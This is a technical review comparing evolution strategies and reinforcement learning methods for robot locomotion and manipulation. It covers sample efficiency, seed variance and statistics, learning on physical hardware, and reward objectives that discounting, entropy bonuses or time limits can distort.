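Salimans and colleagues moved the comparison to neural networks. They used six seeds and gave ES the same network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, as a highly tuned version of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. They then measured how many steps ES needed to match what TRPO had achieved after 5 million. Mania and colleagues later used the same targets for augmented random search (ARS), with linear policies and three seeds. The table gives millions of simulated steps:

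| Simulated robot | TRPO | ES | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 4.59 | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | 5.00 | 2.88 | 0.59 |
| Hopper | 4.56 | 31.6 | 2.00 |
| Two-legged walker | 4.81 | 37.9 | 8.14 |

ES needed less experience than TRPO on the two robots that cannot fall over, but seven to eight times as much on the two that can. ES also needed 5 to 23 times as much experience as ARS. Part of that difference may come from ARS's linear policies, which have far fewer parameters, and part from tuning ARS on the same three seeds that produced its results.

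ARS also needed less computation than ES. On a 48-core machine, half of 100 ARS runs reached the humanoid target within 21 minutes, or about 17 core-hours, compared with 240 core-hours for ES.

ARS had mixed results against newer RL methods. After a million steps, its return was higher than PPO's on the hopper (about 3,050 against 2,300) but much lower on the two-legged walker (about 900 against 3,500). On the half-cheetah, SAC reached about 11,500 after 10 million steps and ARS about 5,000. Mania and colleagues took the RL scores from published graphs instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gaps.

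### Off-policy methods against PPO

Off-policy RL has produced the strongest recent result on wall-clock training time for humanoid walking. Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for two simulated humanoids in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card, using rough terrain, random pushes and varied physics. Their large-scale versions of SAC and TD3, called FastSAC and FastTD3, learned much faster than PPO in wall-clock time. PPO performed poorly when the pushes came every 1 to 3 seconds. On a task of copying human movements, trained with four graphics cards, the off-policy methods did as well as PPO or better.

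Off-policy methods gain most when the simulator is slow, because they can reuse data more than PPO can. Seo and colleagues found that rough terrain often made simulation the bottleneck, and that taking more gradient steps per simulated step usually shortened training.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Over six seeds, PPO often reached a high return sooner than SAC and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. PPO made up for its lower sample efficiency by collecting far more data per minute, because it ran in 2,048 simulations at once while the other two used their default configurations.

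The two results are compatible if parallel simulation and tuning matter more than the choice between on-policy and off-policy learning. Seo and colleagues' experience supports this, because an earlier version of FastSAC was unstable until they changed its settings. An engineer who replaces a well-tuned PPO program with a default version of SAC may well wait longer for a trained policy.

The evidence for using stored data is stronger when rewards are sparse. In *FlashRFCL* (2026), each robot had to learn from a reward for success and a single demonstration. Two off-policy methods learned the tasks, while PPO failed completely over five seeds. The off-policy methods could store the demonstration in their replay buffers, but PPO could only start episodes from states along it. The comparison therefore shows that learning from the demonstration's data helps, but not that PPO fails on sparse rewards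 in general.

None of these comparisons includes ES. The ten minutes that ES needed in 2017 are not directly comparable with the fifteen minutes that Seo and colleagues needed, because ES used 1,440 processor cores and its humanoid did not have to cope with random pushes or rough ground.

### Refining a PPO policy with ES

ES may be more useful near the end of training. Once a policy works fairly well, most small changes in its actions make little difference to the return, so PPO's gradient estimates become small and noisy. In *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025) trained a simulated robot arm with PPO, then switched to ES for the last 17% or 33% of the steps. Their PPO baseline used the same total number of steps.

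They tested Gaussian perturbations and a bounded version, which draws the change to each weight from a triangular distribution with a hard limit. The table gives success rates over nine seeds. The last row is the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of all runs and averages the rest.

| Task | PPO only | PPO, then Gaussian ES | PPO, then bounded ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 75.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |
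| Open a drawer | 67.0% | 75.8% | 97.8% |
| Insert a peg | 53.8% | 57.8% | 72.3% |
| All tasks, interquartile mean | 67.2% | 73.7% | 85.0% |

Hirschowitz and Ramos summarise this as a 26.5% improvement over PPO, which is the relative gain from 67.2% to 85.0%. The absolute gain is 17.8 percentage points.

Results also varied less between seeds. On the drawer task, the standard deviation fell from 31.4 to 1.9 points, so bounded ES seems to have improved results on the seeds where PPO had done badly.

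The evidence that Gaussian ES outperforms PPO is much weaker than the evidence for bounded ES. Hirschowitz and Ramos estimate a 56% chance that a randomly chosen run with Gaussian refinement beats a randomly chosen PPO run, with an interval from 40% to 71%. For bounded ES, they estimate a 74% chance, with an interval from 59% to 87%.

It is also unclear why bounded ES did better. A triangular distribution from −σ to σ has a standard deviation of only 0.41σ, so at the same setting its perturbations are less than half as large as Gaussian ones. Their smaller size, rather than the hard limit, might explain much of the gain. Hirschowitz and Ramos tuned the settings for the triangular version and acknowledge that these may not suit the Gaussian one.

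### Very small policies

Some robots can run only a tiny network. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each, small enough for a cheap microcontroller. They compared ES with a safety-constrained version of SAC on a pole-balancing cart and a quadrotor. Some versions of both methods learned corrections to a fixed controller instead of the whole policy.

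A policy passed only if a statistical check gave 99% confidence that it would fail in at most 1% of situations. The table shows how many of the five network sizes passed:

| Simulated task | SAC | SAC with fixed controller | ES | ES with fixed controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, 50 Hz | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cart and pole, 100 Hz | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

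These counts are not success rates over seeds. A score of 3 means that ES found an acceptable policy for three network sizes.

ES used far more computation than SAC. It ran on up to 1,000 processor cores, for 1 to 4 hours on the cart and sometimes more than 10 hours on the quadrotor, while SAC trained for a million steps in about 3 hours on one core. ES also had the advantage of feedback from the statistical check. Whenever the check found a situation in which an ES policy failed, the program added that situation to the training set and started again. The experiment shows that ES with this much computation and feedback can produce very small, reliable policies, but it does not show how SAC would do with a similar amount of computation and the same feedback.

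Without the fixed controller, the smallest quadrotor networks trained with ES failed the check. Among those that passed, larger networks tended to be safe over a smaller range of starting states. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating gradients with more parameters, though their largest network has only about 1,600.

### What a few seeds can hide

Comparisons like these can change with the random seed. Mania and colleagues cite 2017 work by Henderson and colleagues, which found that many RL methods gave different results with different seeds, settings or even implementations of the same algorithm. Yet researchers commonly used fewer than ten seeds.

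ARS used so little computing time that Mania and colleagues could test this on their own method. After tuning it on three seeds, they ran it with 100 new ones. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five simulated robots, but only 20% of the time on the two-legged walker. With the original three seeds, it had reached the walker's target every time. If the true success rate were 20%, three successes in a row would have a probability of 0.8%.

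Tuning probably explains much of this discrepancy, because Mania and colleagues had chosen the settings that performed best on those three seeds. Some of the later runs that failed were slow and would have reached a high return with more training. Others got stuck in a poor local optimum.

The random seed can change the movement a robot learns as well as its score. Mania and colleagues' humanoid learned to hop on one leg in some runs, and to walk backwards or with a swirling motion in others. ES also produced sideways and backward walks, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with TRPO.

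Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how misleading results from only a few runs can be. They ran each of five RL algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs at random to imitate typical papers. A reliable estimate of the median score across games took 50 to 100 runs, while researchers usually published 3 to 10.

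Small samples also biased the result. For one algorithm, the expected median with 5 runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100, more than a third of its 0.08 improvement over another algorithm. Some papers reported the highest score during training and others the score at the end, and the gap between these two scores was larger than the real difference between the algorithms.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend three changes that work with few runs. Researchers should use the interquartile mean, since it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and less noisy than the median. They should show the whole distribution of scores. They should also report an interval for the overall score, which they can get by repeatedly resampling each task's runs and recalculating the score. With only three runs, these intervals still tend to be too narrow.

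Some recent robot studies follow this advice. Hirschowitz and Ramos used the interquartile mean, intervals and nine seeds. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* plots individual runs, so readers can see failures that would be hidden in an average. Rodrigues, Zeynalpour and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning*, tuned their algorithms on three seeds and tested them on five others, which avoids the problem that Mania and colleagues ran into. However, they chose between four designs for the policy's inputs using only two seeds per design. *FlashRFCL* and *GR2PO* each used five seeds. Reporting seems to have improved more than the number of runs, though these few papers are weak evidence about the field.

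### An interval from five seeds

If the robot learns to walk in four out of five training runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the chance that another run succeeds is 28% to over 99%. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of 48%, because a method with that rate succeeds five times in a row about 2.5% of the time. With 40 successes out of 50, the interval narrows to between 66% and 90%.

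Each seed often gives a success rate rather than a yes or no. Rodrigues and colleagues trained a simulated arm to move a rope-like object to a target, and compared several PPO programs over about four hours of training. One program ran 4 simulations on an ordinary processor and averaged a success rate of 86.0%, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points over five seeds. Another ran 1,024 simulations on a graphics card and averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

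The usual interval for an average of n runs is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation and t is 2.776 for five runs. This gives:

| Program | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 simulations | 86.0 ± 2.776 × 10.8/√5 | 72.6% to 99.4% |
| 1,024 simulations | 95.0 ± 2.776 × 3.2/√5 | 91.0% to 99.0% |

The difference is 9 points, with an interval of about −4 to 22, so the five seeds don't establish that the second program ends with a higher success rate. They do show that it learns faster, since the average height of its learning curve was 0.735, compared with 0.529 for the first program, and the interval for that difference is about 0.10 to 0.31.

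The formula assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve. Success rates near 100% usually don't, especially when one seed fails badly, so an engineer should look at the individual runs too.

More test rollouts cannot make up for too few training seeds. Rodrigues and colleagues later tested one trained policy in 250 episodes with noise and varied physics, and it succeeded in 241. The confidence interval for that policy's success rate is about 93% to 98%, but it does not indicate how good the next training run would be.

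### Sensitivity to settings

ES and ARS have few settings to tune. The basic version of ARS has only the step size, the number of perturbations and their size. Mania and colleagues found that changing these affected success about as much as changing the seed, although the median return fell for the four-legged robot and the humanoid. Salimans and colleagues used one group of settings for all their Atari games and another for all their simulated robots, except for one on/off setting that varied between robots.

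RL has more parts that can fail than ES, such as PPO's clipping or FastSAC's critic and exploration settings, but that doesn't prove ES is easier to use. Having many settings to choose is less of a problem when someone has published good ones for a similar robot, as Seo and colleagues have for two humanoids.

### Sensitivity to corrupted measurements

A bad measurement can affect the two families very differently. If a glitch in the walking robot's speed sensor lasts for one step, it has almost no effect on ES, because the speed term is always between 0 and 1 and the return changes by at most 1 point out of 1,200. But if a glitch triggers the fall test after 100 steps, the episode ends and the return drops to about 120. ES then uses a false score to evaluate every weight in that network. RL can still use the correct rewards from the first 100 steps, although the critic will learn values that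 are too low for the last few states.

Choromanski, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Blackbox Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that black-box methods can break down when rewards are noisy or the robot's movements are unpredictable. Their remedy treats the search for a gradient as a regression problem. Each perturbation z and the resulting change in score y give an approximate equation

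y ≈ z · gradient

The program then looks for the gradient that best fits all the equations. If it minimises the total absolute error, a few false scores have little influence. For example, five measurements of a single slope might be 4, 4, 4, 4 and 104. Their average is 24, but the value with the smallest total absolute error is 4.

Choromanski and colleagues proved that their method can recover an accurate gradient even if up to 23% of the measurements are arbitrarily wrong. It also learned on simulated robots when adversarial noise made competing methods fail. However, without further assumptions, its regression needs at least as many measurements as there are parameters. That is practical for the compact networks they recommend, which have a few hundred parameters, but not for a network with 50,000 weights.

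Ranking the returns uses fewer resources but only partly protects against false scores, which can still move a rollout from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

### Which method to try first

| Situation | Method to try first | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward, fast parallel simulator and a working PPO set-up | PPO | Needs a lot of simulated experience |
| Dense reward, but slow simulation or a need for very short training | Large-scale SAC or TD3, such as FastSAC or FastTD3 | Depends on good settings |
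| Reward only for success, with a demonstration | Off-policy RL with the demonstration in its replay buffer | The evidence comes from few seeds |
| Movement with up to about 100 parameters, scored once per episode | CMA-ES | The movement formula limits what the robot can do |
| Linear policy and many processor cores | ARS | Success can vary greatly between seeds |
| PPO policy that works, but not reliably | A short ES refinement with small perturbations | Compare it with spending the same steps on PPO |
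| Tiny network that must pass a statistical safety check | ES, with failed cases added to training | Can take thousands of core-hours |
| Small policy and some badly wrong scores | ES with robust regression | Needs many rollouts per update |

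## Learning on a physical robot with few trials

Episodes on a physical robot run in real time, so a 20-second episode takes 20 seconds. Someone has to pick the robot up after a fall, and each fall can break a part. The reward also has to come from sensors.

Suppose a person needs 40 seconds to put the walking robot back at its starting point and check it. The robot then completes one episode a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. At 50 steps a second, that is at most 480,000 steps. The table shows how long some typical amounts of training would take at this rate:

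| Training | Amount | Working days on one robot |
|---|---|---|
| The H1-2 humanoid's walking expert, trained in simulation | 300 million steps | 625 |
| PPO in Kim and colleagues' comparison | 10 million steps | 21 |
| One ES update with 1,000 pairs of perturbations | 2,000 episodes | 4.2 |
| Measuring one policy's average return | 100 episodes | 0.2 |

Learning on hardware therefore needs methods that learn much more from each episode. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) reviews methods that learn in about a dozen trials. The successful ones all combined prior knowledge, such as a movement primitive or a simulator, with a learned model of either the return or the robot's dynamics.

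### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits a policy with a few parameters and one score per episode. It fits a probabilistic model to the scores so far, then uses the model to choose the next trial. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar parameters earn similar returns. A kernel expresses how similar two parameter values x and x′ are:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²)

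Here s is how much returns typically vary, and ℓ is the distance over which they stay similar. If the model expects an average return m before any trials and the trials so far earned returns y, its prediction for an untried x has mean μ and standard deviation σ:

μ(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

The matrix K contains the kernel value for every pair of past trials, and the vector k contains the kernel value between x and each past trial. If the returns are noisy, a constant is added to the diagonal of K.

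Take a gait in which only the stride frequency can change. Let m = 500, s = 300 and ℓ = 0.5 strides per second, and ignore noise. The robot has earned 400 at 1.0 strides per second and 800 at 2.0. One common rule for choosing the next trial is to pick the highest value of μ + 2σ:

| Strides per second | Predicted return μ | Uncertainty σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 607 | 178 | 963 |
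| 2.0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 2.5 | 692 | 238 | 1,167 |
| 3.0 | 543 | 297 | 1,138 |

The robot tries 2.5 and earns 950. Refitting the model raises the prediction at 3.0 from 543 to 758 and lowers its uncertainty from 297 to 221. At 3.0, μ + 2σ is now about 1,201, the highest of the five, so the robot tries 3.0 next. Each cycle takes one episode.

*Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (Chatzilygeroudis, Rama et al., 2017) cites earlier work in which this approach greatly shortened gait tuning and the search for ways to compensate for damage.

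The approach fails with many parameters because trials are too far apart for one return to help predict another. Suppose every parameter runs from 0 to 1 and ℓ is 0.25. With one parameter, two random trials have an average squared distance of 1/6, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.26 between their returns. With 30 parameters, the average squared distance is 5 and the correlation is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The model's uncertainty is then almost the same everywhere, and choosing the next trial is little better than guessing. A larger ℓ helps only if the return changes slowly with the parameters, but a walking robot's return can drop sharply after a small parameter change. Finding the highest μ + 2σ also becomes a hard search problem.

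### Learning the dynamics with PILCO and Black-DROPS

Bayesian optimisation gets one number from a 20-second episode, but the same episode contains 1,000 records of how the robot moved after a command. Model-based policy search uses these records to learn the dynamics, then improves the policy inside the learned model. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe a method of this kind called PILCO:

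1. Send random commands to the robot and record what happens.
2. Fit Gaussian processes that predict the change in state from the current state and command.
3. Predict a whole episode under the current policy, approximating the possible states at each step with a Gaussian. Compute the expected cost and its gradient, improve the policy, and repeat until it stops improving.
4. Run the new policy on the robot, add the data and go back to step 2.

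Only steps 1 and 4 use the robot. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. It also learned to stack foam blocks with a $370 robot arm, using a separate 16-parameter policy for each of five blocks. Each policy took about ten 5-second trials, and all five took 230 seconds in total.

PILCO carries the model's uncertainty through its predictions. Early in training, the robot has rarely been near its goal, so the model has to extrapolate. When Deisenroth and colleagues used only the mean prediction and ignored the uncertainty, success on a simulated cart and pole fell from 94.52% to 0%. They explain that the predicted paths became essentially arbitrary and ended far from the goal, where the gradient vanished.

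PILCO needs a differentiable policy and a differentiable reward that it can average over a Gaussian. An episode that ends abruptly when the robot falls doesn't fit this scheme well. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues removed these restrictions in Black-DROPS, which replaces gradient-based optimisation with CMA-ES. Black-DROPS simulates each candidate policy by drawing every next state at random from the Gaussian processes, so the same policy gets a different score each time. CMA-ES tolerates this noise fairly well because it uses only the ranking of the candidates. Black-DROPS also re-evaluates some candidates and, if their ranks change too often, widens the search so that the candidates differ more.

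On a simulated pendulum, both methods found a working policy in about three 4-second episodes. On the cart and pole, PILCO took about four and Black-DROPS about five. The table gives the share of 120 runs that succeeded within 15 episodes:

| Method | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Black-DROPS with a neural network policy | 100% | 93.3% |
| The same without model uncertainty | 100% | 90.0% |
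| PILCO | 89.2% | 92.5% |

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues then ran Black-DROPS ten times on a real arm with four joints, which had to move its tip to a target. The program was not given the reward formula, so it learned a model of the reward from measured values. It found a working policy within five episodes, or 20 seconds of movement. When it ignored the model's uncertainty, it needed about six episodes.

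Uncertainty therefore mattered much less for Black-DROPS than for PILCO, probably because its optimiser, CMA-ES, searches widely and doesn't use gradients, which can vanish and leave a search stuck. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) returns to gradients but estimates them from sampled rollouts, which is also how Black-DROPS estimates its scores.

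Computing time limits both methods. Black-DROPS needed about 25 minutes of computation on 12 processor cores for eight cart-pole episodes, and PILCO was slower. A Gaussian process compares every record with every other, so 20,000 records would need a matrix with 400 million entries. The usual kernel also assumes smooth dynamics, which makes foot contacts hard to model. Both methods have had their best results on arms and poles, where a few hundred records are enough.

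### Walking from scratch in 20 minutes

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, a small quadruped with 12 joints, to walk, starting from an untrained network. It learned within 20,000 control steps in all four runs on flat ground. At 20 steps a second, this is about 17 minutes of movement, or 20 minutes including resets and other delays. The robot also learned to walk on a foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. Earlier work used 1.2 billion simulated steps to train a controller for the same model of robot, but that controller had to handle many terrains with a single policy.

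The algorithm was a version of SAC that made 20 critic updates and one actor update after every step. It used layer normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to keep the critic from overfitting. In simulation, plain SAC with 20 updates per step needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. Several ways of regularising the critic reduced this number, so regularising it at all seems to matter more than the exact method.

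The set-up mattered as much as the algorithm. Smith and colleagues kept each joint target within 0.2 or 0.4 radians of a default pose, because the simulated robot made no progress without these limits. On hardware, they switched to a default pose that led to fewer failures. They also optimised the code so that a laptop could finish all 20 critic updates between consecutive motor commands.

Measuring the reward also caused problems. An early version rewarded speed along the robot's own forward axis, and the robot learned to dive onto its head because pitching forward briefly made it move fast along that axis. Smith and colleagues fixed this by measuring speed parallel to the ground. Outdoors, they had to replace an external tracking system with an onboard estimator that consistently underestimated the robot's speed.

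A sensor error like this changes which policy is best. If the walking robot's speed sensor read 20% low, the speed term would peak at a true speed of 1.25 metres per second instead of 1. Smith and colleagues' reward was less sensitive to such errors because it gave the maximum score for any measured speed between the target and twice the target.

The 20 minutes do not include time spent tuning the set-up in simulation. The robot used a separate policy from earlier work to get up after falls, so it had to learn only to walk. A person still had to turn it around when it left the training area. The reward was zero while its feet were off the ground.

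### The downward spiral after simulation

Training in simulation first would avoid most of the early falls, but further training on hardware can then make the policy worse. As and colleagues studied this problem in more than 100 hardware training runs on three robots:

| Robot | Task | Problem with the simulated policy on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda arm | Find, grasp and lift a cube using small greyscale images | Reached the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it |
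| Unitree Go1 quadruped | Walk at commanded velocities | Was not very stable |
| Remote-controlled race car | Park at a target as fast as possible | Often overshot the target |

The quadruped's drop in performance on hardware was partly deliberate. In simulation, As and colleagues trained it on only a third of the usual range of forward speeds, because a policy trained on the full range already walked well on hardware. Policies trained with PPO also lost performance on hardware, so the drop did not come from the choice of SAC.

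A policy trained in simulation chooses actions that work well under the simulator's physics. On the real robot, these actions lead to states where the critic's predictions are badly wrong. Training the actor on these predictions takes the robot into even less familiar states. After enough episodes, the policy can be worse than it was before hardware training.

As and colleagues explain this with an earlier bound on how much a policy improves over several updates:

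J(last policy) − J(first policy) ≥ Σₙ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( A(s, a) − 2|ε(s, a)| ) ]

The outer sum runs over the updates, A is the advantage of the new policy's actions over the previous policy, and ε is the critic's error. If the advantage averages 0.5 points per step and the error is 0.1, the bound guarantees an improvement. If the error is 0.4, the bound is negative and the policy may get worse.

To check the explanation, they trained a simulated race car under slightly changed physics and compared the critic's predictions with the returns that followed. The critic overestimated the return in a large share of states in an unstable run, while most of its errors in a stable run were close to zero.

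### Why the actor should learn slowly

Every actor update makes the critic's predictions slightly out of date. Slowing down the actor, as in TD3, gives the critic time to catch up. For this, As and colleagues draw on two-timescale stochastic approximation, the mathematics of two linked learning processes that run at very different speeds.

Their recipe has three parts.

- Keep the simulator's data. At the start of hardware training, half of each batch comes from simulation, and this share falls to zero over five episodes. The critic's predictions are more accurate on the old data, which steadies its updates, but the data has to go eventually because it describes the wrong physics.
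- Update the actor only once for every 20 critic updates. With 1,250 critic updates per episode, this gives about 62 actor updates.
- Give the actor a low learning rate of 0.00001. In simulated tests, they compared this with 0.0003. Together, the two changes to the actor could reduce how far it moves in an episode by a factor of up to about 600.

When the simulator's data is unavailable, the alternative is a warm start, in which the robot runs the policy from simulation unchanged for 5 to 20 episodes before training begins.

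On hardware, As and colleagues repeated each experiment with three seeds:

| Change | Robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Update the actor as often as the critic, at the same learning rate | All three | Training failed to improve the policy, even after a warm start |
| Leave out the warm start, with no stored data | All three | Much worse on the quadruped and car, but the arm still learned well |
| Add data from earlier hardware runs | All three | Faster learning as data accumulated over four successive runs |
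| Start with 10% or 90% new data in each batch | Arm and car | Both worked, but more new data made learning faster and less stable |
| Pretrain in 128 simulations instead of 8,192 | Quadruped | Similar score in simulation, but much lower reward on hardware |

Keeping the simulator's data also made learning considerably faster and more stable than a warm start did. In simulated transfers, TD3 behaved much like SAC. Its standard delay of two critic updates per actor update was too short to prevent large drops.

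With the full method, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including resets and data transfer over the internet. After 20 episodes, the car parked faster and more precisely than before.

The evidence for slowing down the actor is strong, because the faster version failed on all three robots. The experiment changed the update frequency and the learning rate together, so it does not show how much each contributes. Smith and colleagues also used 20 critic updates per actor update to train their quadruped, which suggests that this ratio works for learning from scratch as well.

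### Fine-tuning large pretrained policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers train it mostly to imitate demonstrations of many tasks, often from many robots. Such a model can often do a new task after a few dozen more demonstrations, but not reliably. In 2026, several groups used RL on physical robots to make these models more reliable.

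In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) started from a VLA model called π0.5. If it did poorly on a task, they first trained it on demonstrations until it succeeded at least about 40% of the time. During RL, π0.5 proposes several short sequences of movements, and a small second network suggests a limited correction to each. A critic scores the original and corrected versions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. This could favour sequences that the critic overrates, but the limit on the corrections probably reduces that risk by ruling out very unusual movements. π0.5 keeps learning by imitation, so the program never has to differentiate the critic's score through it.

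The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and simple rules detected success. For scooping candy, the program counted pixels of the right colour in the spoon and near the target container. A person could also take over the controls at any time, and the system learned from these corrections. The table shows successes in 30 test episodes for four of the eight tasks, and the average for all eight:

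| Task | Robot time in minutes | Demonstrations only | Imitation of human corrections | EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg | 18 | 16 | 18 | 30 |
| Hang the second bulb of a string of lights | 35 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| Put a flower in a bottle | 14 | 14 | 24 | 30 |
| Pocket a pool ball | 18 | 23 | 14 | 30 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 19.1 | 20.5 | 22.1 | 30 |

Thirty successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 88%, but with perfect scores on all eight tasks, it is very unlikely that the rate is that low on most of them. The human corrections do not explain the whole gain, because imitating them without a reward raised the average by less than two successes and made the pool shot worse.

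Su, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Precision*, tested their system on nine chemistry tasks, most of which needed an accuracy of a millimetre or better. After an average of 45.8 minutes of online training per task, it succeeded in 98.3% of tests, with 20 tests per task. A π0.5 model trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 67.8%, even though it had more demonstrations per task. The largest gain was on a two-armed task, cleaning a test tube with a brush, where success rose from 10% to 95% after 87 minutes of training.

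Su and colleagues also worried that an unreliable critic would make the policy drift. Early in training, their policy learned mostly by imitating successful and human-corrected movements, and they penalised it for changing too much from its starting point. Neither study compares this approach with slowing down the actor.

Both studies also tested HIL-SERL, an earlier system that trains a small policy from scratch with human corrections. It had reached near-perfect success in its original experiments after 1 to 2.5 hours, but averaged only 2.8% on the chemistry tasks and 18% on four of Dong and colleagues' tasks. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a much wider range of starting positions. With more data, HIL-SERL's successes at picking up a cube rose from 0 to 27 out of 30. A pretrained model seems to help most when starting positions vary widely.

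Other methods have needed much more robot time. Su and colleagues cite an average of 12.1 hours of rollouts per task for the RL-100 system, and more than 1,000 rollouts per task for another VLA model, π*0.6.

Robot time also leaves out much of the work. Dong and colleagues' 19.1 minutes cover the robot's movements during RL, but not the demonstrations or the time people spent on resets. Large models are slow to run, which is a problem when objects move. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) separates slow movement planning from fast corrections based on new observations to extend EXPO-FT to tasks such as balancing a ball.

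Another way to save robot time is to do the RL inside a learned model, as PILCO does, but with a video-prediction network as the model. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that this kind of training takes 25 to 35 hours of computation per task and needs no manual resets. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), RL with feedback from a learned model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, which is still well below the success rates of the two systems that practised on the robot itself.

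## When the optimiser falls short of the written reward

Some trained policies earn a return far below what the written reward allows. One cause of this optimisation shortfall is that most optimisers maximise something slightly different from the written reward. Another is that the search stops early at a local optimum, a policy that earns more than any similar policy but less than the best possible one.

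### Discounting makes a later fall cheap

The table shows scores at several discount factors for the walking robot's three behaviours and a fourth. In the fourth, the robot holds the target speed by letting its body tip slowly forward. This cuts its effort to 0.10, but the robot falls after 100 steps.

| γ | Walks | Stands still | Lurches, then falls | Tips forward, then falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
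| 1 | 1,200 | 498 | 57 | 140 |
| 0.99 | 120 | 49.8 | 36.0 | 88.8 |
| 0.97 | 40.0 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 44.4 |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 4.98 | 5.68 | 14.0 |

At γ = 0.99, standing still scores higher than the lurch. At γ = 0.9, the lurch scores higher, although its undiscounted return is 57, compared with 498 for standing still. This reversal may even help, because a lurch is closer to a walk than standing still is. More worryingly, the last column shows that tipping forward scores higher than walking at γ = 0.97 and below, so a perfect optimiser would train a robot that falls over after two seconds.

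Seo and colleagues' humanoids walked well with γ = 0.97, so falls that raise the discounted return in this way may be rare in practice. It is still worth computing the undiscounted return of any policy trained with a low γ.

### An entropy bonus can favour the wrong behaviour

SAC adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. Suppose the walking robot can stand with random noise of 0.2 radian on each of its 12 joints, but must reduce the noise to 0.05 to walk. The entropy of Gaussian noise grows with the logarithm of its size, so the entropy bonus for standing is 12 × ln 4 × α, or 16.6α, more per step than for walking. Under the written reward, walking beats standing by 0.702. Walking still scores higher with α = 0.01, when the extra bonus for standing is 0.17, but standing scores higher with α = 0.05, when it is 0.83.

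*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows the effect in a simple two-step task. Half of the first actions lead to a good state and the other half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the actions earn 1 point and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point. The best policy goes to the good state and then chooses one of the actions that earn a point.

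SAC values a state at α log ∫ exp(Q/α) da, where the integral runs over all actions, here from −1 to 1. With α = 1, and ignoring the small discount, this gives

good state: log(0.2 × e¹) ≈ −0.6

bad state: log(2 × e⁻¹) ≈ −0.3

SAC's objective gives the bad state a higher value because the policy can act at random there without making things worse. SAC therefore learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one. More training would not help because it does not change the objective, but lowering α would, since the bad state has the higher value only when α is above about 0.87.

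Zhang and colleagues also proved that one can add a trap like this to any state of any task with continuous actions, without changing the truly best policy elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how often robots meet such traps. Their quadrotor experiment is more direct evidence. SAC quickly learned to follow a path with simplified flight dynamics but always failed with a more realistic model, where PPO could succeed.

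Zhang and colleagues accept that entropy still helps on tasks that benefit from robust exploration, including many standard benchmarks.

### A time limit is not a fall

The walking robot's episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps, but only the fall is a real ending. If the training code treats the step limit as a real ending too, the critic's target for the last step of a perfect walk is 1.2, when it should be 1.2 + 0.99 × 120 = 120.

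The critic's inputs usually don't include elapsed time, so it can't distinguish the last step from any other step of the same gait, and it learns a compromise value for them. If every step looked identical, that value would be about 109 for 1,000-step episodes and 90 for 300-step ones. Robots that fall early never reach the time limit, so the error lowers only the value of good policies.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this on standard simulated robots. Ordinary PPO often kept up at first with a version that received the remaining time as an input, then levelled off as more episodes reached the limit. With γ = 1, ordinary PPO often did much worse, and on the hopper it learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus. Raising γ to give more weight to the reward lost in a fall can therefore make this problem worse.

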